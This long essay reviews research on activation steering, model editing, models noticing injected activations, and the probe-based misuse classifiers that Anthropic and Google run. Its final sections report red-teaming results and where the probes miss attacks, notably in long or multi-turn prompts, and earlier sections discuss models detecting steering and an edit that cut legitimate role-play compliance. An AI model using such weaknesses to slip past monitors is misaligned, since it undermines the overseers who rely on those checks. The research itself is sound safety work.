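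The Gemma 3 result is a good reason to measure both limits in large models, which few researchers have done. But the result is weak evidence of a general trend, especially since Wu, Zhao and Chen could steer every model they tested, up to 72 billion parameters, once they had tuned the settings.

### Recovering while the push continues

The narrowing argument depends on capable models being able to recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that one large model sometimes recovers. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and amplified an unrelated SAE latent at every token of the answer. They set the strength separately for each latent so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

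In one case, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions while it answered a question about probability. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though it still contained a stray reference to optics.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of its answers improved as a result. In the four smaller models (2 to 27 billion parameters), fewer than 1% of answers recovered this way. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Recovery was most common at steering strengths slightly below the usual setting, because weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering left the model unable to correct anything.

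McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. The choice of layer may also matter. They steered the largest model 41% of the way through, which left 59% of its layers after the steering, compared with 38 to 52% in the other models. The measure also counts only explicit restarts, so a smaller model whose answer drifted back to the question without one would score zero.

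Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the topic after any digression raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction made restarts about four times as common but no more likely to succeed. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts without improving their success rate.

#### How much of the recovery comes from reading the text

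A model that restarts its answer may have detected the steering in its activations, or it may only have read its own off-topic words. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered answers to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with 2 to 3% and about 50% for the steered model. The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to succeed.

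Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the push continues. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text in 447 cases of recovery, scoring relevance:

| Text before the scored passage | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text, as long as the model's own correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own off-topic start and restart | 54.5 |

Some on-topic text improved the score by about 22 points and a natural recovery improved it by about 46, so recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that opposes the steering. Selection may also explain part of it, since the natural recoveries were included because they had gone well, whereas the other two conditions were fresh attempts.

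There is some evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 latents that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers. Setting them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random latents did not lower it. But these latents may help the model judge its own text, which it could do without being aware of the steering.

Models explicitly recover from steering in 3.8% of answers, which is too rare to eliminate the range of usable steering strengths. If larger models do resist steering much more strongly, most of that resistance must happen without explicit recovery.

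### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer from a network, another can silently compensate by changing its output. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later components compensate when a single attention head is ablated. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Ablating it would lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changed, so if the score falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found such self-repair in models of many sizes and several families, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one word to the next.

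Some of the repair involves no backup component. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of self-repair.

One reader of the Gemma 3 post suggested that resistance to steering comes from self-repair. If so, and if resistance grows with size, larger models should repair themselves better. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the reverse in six Pythia models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers ablated the heads that retrieve "Mary" until the expected fall in its lead over "John" was about 0.8, and then measured the actual fall:

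| Parameters | Expected fall | Actual fall | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models slightly overcompensated for the damage, while the two largest repaired only about a third of it. Much of the difference comes from heads that lower a word's score when earlier heads have already promoted it. After the damage, the earlier heads promote the word less, so these heads subtract less. They normally subtract about 1.1 from the lead in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so subtracting less restores much less of the lead in the largest model.

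Backup heads still help in the largest model. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from adjusting, the fall grew from 0.58 to 0.88. But the net contribution of the other attention heads was small, possibly because some changed in ways that worsened the damage.

These results cover only one task, and a network that is bad at replacing a missing signal could still be good at cancelling an added one. But the results remove the main reason to expect that self-repair makes larger models harder to steer.

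### Whether models notice that their activations were altered

If a model could tell that it was being steered, it might behave differently, which would make tests that rely on steering less trustworthy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect steering. The experimenter tells the model that a "thought" may have been injected, adds a concept vector in only some trials, and asks whether the model detects anything. The models sometimes reported the injection and named the concept before their text had given any clue to it. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did so in about 20% of trials, according to *Latent Introspection* (2026).

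A small model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection is weak evidence that it does. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) shows that steering Llama 3.1 8B can make it more likely to say "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Tests therefore need trials without an injection, and preferably unrelated questions too.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 3 27B noticed 10.8% of injections at one strength and never reported one that hadn't happened. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to distinguish injections from their absence appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

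The same study suggests that chat models can detect more injections than they report. Ablating the refusal direction in Gemma raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The study also found features that respond to many different injections and suppress the features that make the model answer "no" by default.

Researchers disagree about what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that they detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate but questions whether it involves the model representing its own state at all, since simple sensitivity to irregularities could produce the same reports.

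A model may need little to report correctly where its activations were altered. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations of one, and asked which it was. Early in pretraining, a linear probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe reached 37.2% even before any training, so an alteration leaves a detectable trace that doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

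The alteration was also very large, at four times the typical norm of the residual stream. When Rubin and colleagues made it in layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. A model's ability to notice an alteration this large is weak evidence that it would notice ordinary steering, which is often smaller than the residual stream's norm.

#### Size, training and resistance

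There is no clear evidence that untrained noticing grows with size. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested seven chat models before and after fine-tuning them to report injected concepts. None of the fine-tuned models raised a false alarm when there was no injection:

| Model | Detection before fine-tuning | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% |
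| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the larger Qwen 2.5 model detected more than the smaller one, but the smaller Llama model detected more than the larger one. After fine-tuning, the larger model did better in both families, which suggests larger models may learn the skill more easily. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, however, and Gemma with 9 billion parameters did better than Llama with 70 billion.

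After fine-tuning, Gemma could detect vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference-in-means vectors used in training, but it almost completely failed to detect other kinds. Fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Slightly weakening the changes made by fine-tuning recovered some of that loss without reducing detection.

Fine-tuning models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after fine-tuning. The increase ranged from 4 points in the smaller Qwen to 25 in Gemma. Under strong steering, the original models often produced garbled text, which doesn't count as the intended answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have widened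 the range of strengths at which steering worked.

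## Whether finding where a model stores something helps to edit it

A weight edit stays in the model, whereas steering lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the vector. Many methods for editing facts first find where the model stores a fact, then change the weights there. But researchers can edit most facts in layers that don't seem to store them, and tracing a particular fact is almost no help in deciding where to edit it.

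### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which became the standard way to look for a fact. Unlike a probe, it changes an activation and measures what happens to the answer. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and answers "Seattle". The researcher stores every activation.
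2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the words "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back one stored activation, at one layer and one token, and lets the later layers run as usual.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where information about the subject passes through the network.

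Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs, the feed-forward networks in each layer, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

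### The ROME edit

The last step of an MLP multiplies an internal vector k by a matrix W and adds the result, v = Wk, to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key identifying the subject and v is the value retrieved for it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W so that a chosen key k\* maps to a new value v\*.

The key is the average of k at the last token of the subject's name, over many short random contexts. The value is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. Tracing therefore determines only where to edit, since the content of the edit is optimised for its effect on the output.

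The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (u·k\*), with u = C⁻¹k\*

where C is the covariance of the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, computed without subtracting the mean. Of all the matrices that send k\* to v\*, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys the least. For any other key k, the output changes by

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) · (u·k)/(u·k\*)

This edit adds a steering vector, v\* − Wk\*, scaled by how strongly a detector, u, responds to the key. The vector has full strength for the edited subject and some strength for any other key that overlaps with u. The detector is also a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, since it multiplies the key by an inverse covariance.

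Suppose keys and values have only two coordinates, and that the first coordinate of a value promotes "Seattle" and the second promotes "Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1, 0). Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0.6, 0.8). If W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), both keys map to (1, 0), which is Seattle. To move the Space Needle to Paris, set v\* = (0, 1). The result depends on C:

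| Key | Value before | After, with C the identity | After, with C from the two landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Pike Place Market (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Some other subject (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.25, −0.75) |

With C the identity, u equals k\*, and the edit moves the market most of the way to Paris because its key overlaps with the Space Needle's by 0.6. Computing C from the two landmarks' keys gives u = (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the market's key, so the market stays in Seattle. But the third subject now changes, because its key wasn't used to compute C. This kind of edit leaves a subject unchanged only if its key is perpendicular to u, so if the other keys point in every direction, no choice of u can leave all their subjects unchanged.

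ROME worked well on the tests of the time. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the questions in one standard set. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a high success rate was not strong evidence for the theory of storage behind ROME.

### Comparing tracing with edit success

If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, but many of the facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20. The researchers edited every fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability P of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

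score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing located the fact. In most other layers it was close to zero. A regression over all the edits gave the same picture:

| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
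| Both | 94.8% |

These figures make the choice of layer look more important than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and all the others. With scores this high, there is also little variation left for tracing to predict.

The follow-up experiments are more convincing because editing success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and adding the tracing effect raised that by at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial problem designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle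 layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The researchers attribute this to every layer adding to the same residual stream, which lets an edit in one layer override what several others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. Meng and colleagues had guessed that any MLP in the middle layers could store any fact equally well. The result therefore weakens the case for choosing a layer by tracing more than it weakens their account of how models recall facts. Tracing also led researchers to the last token of the subject's name, which is on average a better place to edit than other tokens.

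### Choosing one layer for the whole model

Tracing can locate the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. These are only a few examples, but they leave three candidate layers for anyone who wants to edit this fact.

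Tracing does better at choosing one layer for all edits to a model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer of three models with up to 12 billion parameters. One fixed layer usually worked nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. In Gemma 3, for example, the fixed layer reached 97.6% on one dataset, while using the best layer for each fact reached 99.97%. The best fixed layer varied much less between datasets than between models, so a small trial set is enough to find it.

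They also offer a shortcut that avoids trying every layer. For each layer L, it adds up over the trial facts

g(old answer)·g(new answer)

where g is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer with respect to the weights of L. The layer with the highest total is the one to edit. In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way beat those chosen by tracing by only about 2% on an overall score, and tracing in turn beat choosing at random. The gap can be much larger, though. On biographies in Gemma 3, edits reached 85% accuracy at the best fixed layer and 68% at the layer chosen by tracing.

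Some researchers still report that tracing helps to choose where to edit. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that reads images, editing layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a demanding test of generalisation, against 70.9 for editing the last three layers. Both results compare averages for a few settings, so they don't conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing fails to distinguish one fact from another.

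### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers also often edit a candidate location and take the resulting change in behaviour as proof that the location was right. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) built a case in which this evidence looks excellent but gives no support for the chosen location.

One study started from an earlier method for making a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each chosen head's output the difference between that head's mean output for true answers and its mean output for false ones. Changing the chosen heads worked much better than changing 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. On this evidence alone, truthfulness seems to be stored in the chosen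 heads.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference in means with the best intervention they could find. For each set of heads, they trained a vector b to add and a second vector a that sets the strength from the heads' current output o:

o ← o + (a·o)b

At the chosen heads, this was about as good as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. But it was often just as good at the same random heads where the simple method had failed. In a later test of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the fine-tuned model, though none of those five had an accurate probe.

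The original difference between chosen and random heads therefore came from the quality of the vectors added to them. In a head where the probe does badly, the difference in means is mostly noise, so adding it does little. This result covers one behaviour in one fairly old model, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself confirm where a model stores something.

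### When the location did matter

Location can matter a great deal if the goal is to remove a fact rather than change the answer to one prompt. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the layers where the model looks up the sport, they trained probes on every layer to predict it and looked for where accuracy rises fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, and compared the result with editing the same number of parameters chosen by causal tracing and with editing the whole model.

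The old answers were harder to recover after the edits to the lookup layers. The models were less likely to give them when the question was changed to multiple choice. When the researchers retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, the other half came back more slowly or not at all. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model.

Guo and colleagues argue that this happens because tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so it also picks out later components that turn the recalled sport into an answer. Changing those later components can stop one kind of prompt from eliciting the fact while leaving it in the activations, so another prompt can still elicit it. Detection was useful here because the researchers looked for where the information appears rather than where a probe scores best. The edits were small, though, with only 16 or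 64 facts in some of the main experiments.

In a newer example concerning behaviour, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) made models less willing to lie when told to (*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*). They gave each model the same questions with orders to answer falsely and with orders to answer truthfully, and found the inputs to each weight matrix that were at least 2.7 times as active in the first case. They then weakened, deleted or reversed the largest weights attached to those inputs. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the share of honest answers on one benchmark rose from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 78.7% for steering and 77.4% for a prompt asking for honesty.

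The edit depended on choosing the right weights, since deleting random weights of similar size changed the rate of lying by only 0.3 points. But knowing which weights were changed isn't enough to tell where the edit acts. In three models, the selected weights were spread through the network or concentrated in later layers, yet nearly all of the effect came from the first half of the network. The edit works while the model processes the instruction to lie, and whether it will lie is largely determined by the time it writes the answer.

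This edit has the same kind of side effect as the Space Needle example. In four models, the edit reduced compliance with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play and counterfactuals by 8 to 29 points. This is unsurprising, since some of the prompts used to find the weights asked for false answers as part of a story. The edit also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 3.4 points on average, about twice as much as steering did.

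### How edits fare outside the benchmark

Early papers on editing reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six established methods to correct a Llama 2 chat model's wrong answers. The average success rate was 38.5% when they tested the edited model like any other model, compared with about 96% under the tests usually used for editing.

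Most of the difference comes from how researchers had scored the edits. The usual test gives the model the same bare question used for the edit. As the model writes its answer, the test feeds it the correct previous words, a practice known as teacher forcing, and cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. It then gives credit for each matching word. Yang, Sun and colleagues removed these aids from tests of Llama 3 8B. In this table, each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it:

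| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions to the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Let the model read its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Have another model judge the whole answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

WISE stores edits in a separate memory. Every method's score drops most when the model is allowed to decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then carried on, repeating it (for example, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen") or adding something false. Part of this problem is easy to fix, because earlier implementations left out the token that marks the end of an answer, so the edit never taught the model to stop there.

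Edits made one after another succeeded much less often. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate across the six methods was about 9%, and ROME's was 0.1% in each of the three models tested. Later edits overwrote earlier ones and were also less effective. This is easy to understand from ROME's formula, in which every edit slightly moves all the keys that overlap with its detector, including those of earlier edits.

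#### Related facts

Changing one fact in a model should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes a footballer's club to Inter Miami, the model should also give a new answer about which city the player works in. Portability measures how well edits carry over in this way, and it is much lower than success on the edited question itself. Datta and colleagues' edits to Gemma 3 12B succeeded 95% of the time on the edited question but scored 52% on portability, even at a well-chosen layer. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 99% and 48%.

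The simplest alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) reports that, on two benchmarks of related facts, prompting did better than MEMIT for small numbers of edits but badly for many edits at once. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. Knowledge of a general rule may be even harder to change in one place. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the formula and description of a rule to layers 2–4 of GPT-J and instances of the rule to layers 13–15, so it edits the two groups separately.

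#### What has replaced ROME

The problem of many edits now looks much more tractable. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that researchers had dismissed fine-tuning because they used it in an odd way, training on each fact until the model had memorised it and then never returning to it. They instead went through all the facts repeatedly in small batches, as in ordinary training, and changed only one small part of the network. These are results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits, with free generation:

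| Method | New answer given | Given when rephrased | General ability (57.3 before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7 |
| RLEdit | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuning in one place | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0 |

AlphaEdit builds on ROME by restricting each change to directions that do not affect known keys. RLEdit trains a second network to generate the edits. In a Mistral model, AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 3.3%, whereas fine-tuning reached 98.9%. The comparison favours fine-tuning, however, because it can train on old facts again and the other methods do not revisit them. A developer who receives new facts every week would have to keep the old ones and train on them again.

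Yang, Tang and colleagues also tried editing Llama 3 8B in 160 places, covering every layer and several parts of each. The edits worked almost perfectly in nearly all of them. Edits in early layers carried over best to rephrased questions, while edits in later layers did less damage to general ability. Location therefore still matters in this method, but a researcher can find a good one by measuring these effects, without knowing where the model stored the old fact.

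Other recent methods handle long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests a method on up to 2 million edits. *HoReN* (2026) keeps each edit as a separate entry that the model looks up when it gets a matching question, so new entries don't disturb old ones. It reports success rates of at least 99% after 10,000 edits in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Editing larger models

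No known law describes how editing changes with model size, and there is little evidence on the question. Most studies use models with about 7 billion parameters, partly because methods like ROME need large covariance matrices that take a lot of compute to calculate for bigger models.

The widest comparison of fact editing across model sizes comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues, who made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. When they edited at the same relative depth, models of every size gave the new answer at least 99% of the time. On rephrased questions, success fell from 83% at 7 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion and about 68% in the two largest models. They searched for the best layer to edit only in the smallest model, so the decline may reflect a worse choice of layer in the larger ones.

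Two rival methods show how much this can matter. These are the shares of edits that succeeded:

| Method | 7B | 14B, same layer number | 14B, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 37.3% | 8.9% | 30.5% |
| UltraEdit | 44.1% | 12.5% | 34.2% |
| Fine-tuning in one place | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The first two methods seem to collapse in the larger model when they edit the same layer number as in the smaller one. Most of the collapse disappears when they edit at the same relative depth instead. Wu, Zhao and Chen found the same problem in steering.

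Smaller comparisons add little evidence about the effect of model size. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), which edits coding models to stop them recommending outdated functions, found similar performance at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that their edit against lying has a larger effect in larger models. In five of six comparisons, the gain in honest answers grew by 17 to 35 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The gain reached 75.5 points in Qwen2.5 32B, which means the unedited model answered honestly at most 24.5% of the time. The unedited Qwen2.5 3B already answered honestly 81.7% of the time, so it could have gained at most 18.3 points. Much of the trend must therefore come from larger models lying more often when told to, which leaves the edit more to correct. Prompts and other methods also improved with size,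 and the edit's lead over the best of them didn't grow.

How well a model edits itself is separate from how easily others can edit it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters tools to repair themselves. The smallest made no edit, the next two broke themselves, and only the largest improved. The largest model was better at testing its changes, but this doesn't show that its weights were easier to change.

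### What an edit needs besides a location

An edit can fail even when it is made where tracing locates the fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Tracing located facts in much the same place as in ordinary models, and edits worked best at the same token, the last one of the subject's name. One-token answers were easy to change, but success dropped sharply with longer answers.

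The value was at fault because the optimiser had only searched for a vector that produced the new answer when every word of the answer was blank. While writing "Inter Miami", however, the model passes through a state in which one word is filled in and the other is still blank. Including these partly filled states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance without moving the edit. Finding a place to write is therefore the easier part of editing. The edit also needs a value that works in the conditions that arise in use, and a detector that responds to rephrased questions about the subject but not to questions about neighbouring subjects.

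This is also why a failure to steer along a probe's direction doesn't show that a model can't be edited. Such an experiment tests one direction, chosen because it separates examples, and usually applies it with the same strength to every input. An edit can use a different direction and vary its strength with the input. Wang and Veitch's trained interventions did both, and they worked at heads where adding the difference in means had often had no effect.

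Roy and colleagues' steering vectors corrected no factual errors, but fine-tuning a single part of a network can change thousands of wrong answers because the researcher supplies the right answer to each question. The need for those answers is also the main limit of such edits, since they can correct only mistakes that somebody has already found.

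## How developers of frontier models use detection and steering

Anthropic and Google DeepMind run probes on live traffic to help decide whether to answer a request. Anthropic's published uses of steering are mostly experiments before a model's release, when a bad result harms no user. Anthropic also announced steering as a safeguard in one product, Claude Fable 5, and withdrew it within days.

### Probes as a first filter

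Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can get past this training, so developers also add classifiers to detect misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used separate language models to check prompts and replies. The system raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

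A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier, because the model has already computed the activations that the probe reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

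The probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. They then weight each position t in the training loss in proportion to

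exp(z_t)

where z_t is the averaged score. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, the opening gets only about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

In the full system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made by fine-tuning the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

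z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

Anthropic tested a two-stage system, in which a probe escalates some exchanges to a second stage, for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. The probe can therefore flag much more traffic than a classifier that blocks requests by itself. OpenAI also uses two tiers for biology, but its first tier only checks whether the text is about biology.

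The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards. A weighted average of their scores did better than either score alone. The two scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives:

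| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

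The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. If the older system added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the system with a probe adds less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's headline comparison with 0.38% suggests, because the older system in the table had a rate of only 0.073%. The two-stage system without a probe had a slightly lower refusal rate than the one with a probe.

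The evidence that the probe makes the system more robust is weak. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but at the rate for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found only 1.7 on average. No red-teamer got either system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, though experts outside the testing programme managed this with the system without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. It is fair to conclude that the probe cut the cost about eightfold with no visible loss of protection.

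Anthropic uses the same arrangement against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the release, reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark on exploiting flaws in a browser engine, taking 27 turns on average. On most interfaces, a flagged request falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. False alarms still matter because the filters for cybersecurity and biology cover much legitimate work. According to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

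### What Google's probes miss

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published account of probe errors. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the figures below are for research versions.

Prompts to Gemini can be a million tokens long, and training on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested whether they still worked on long ones. The last column shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked directly whether a prompt was an attack:

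| Error | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, short harmless security questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
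| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
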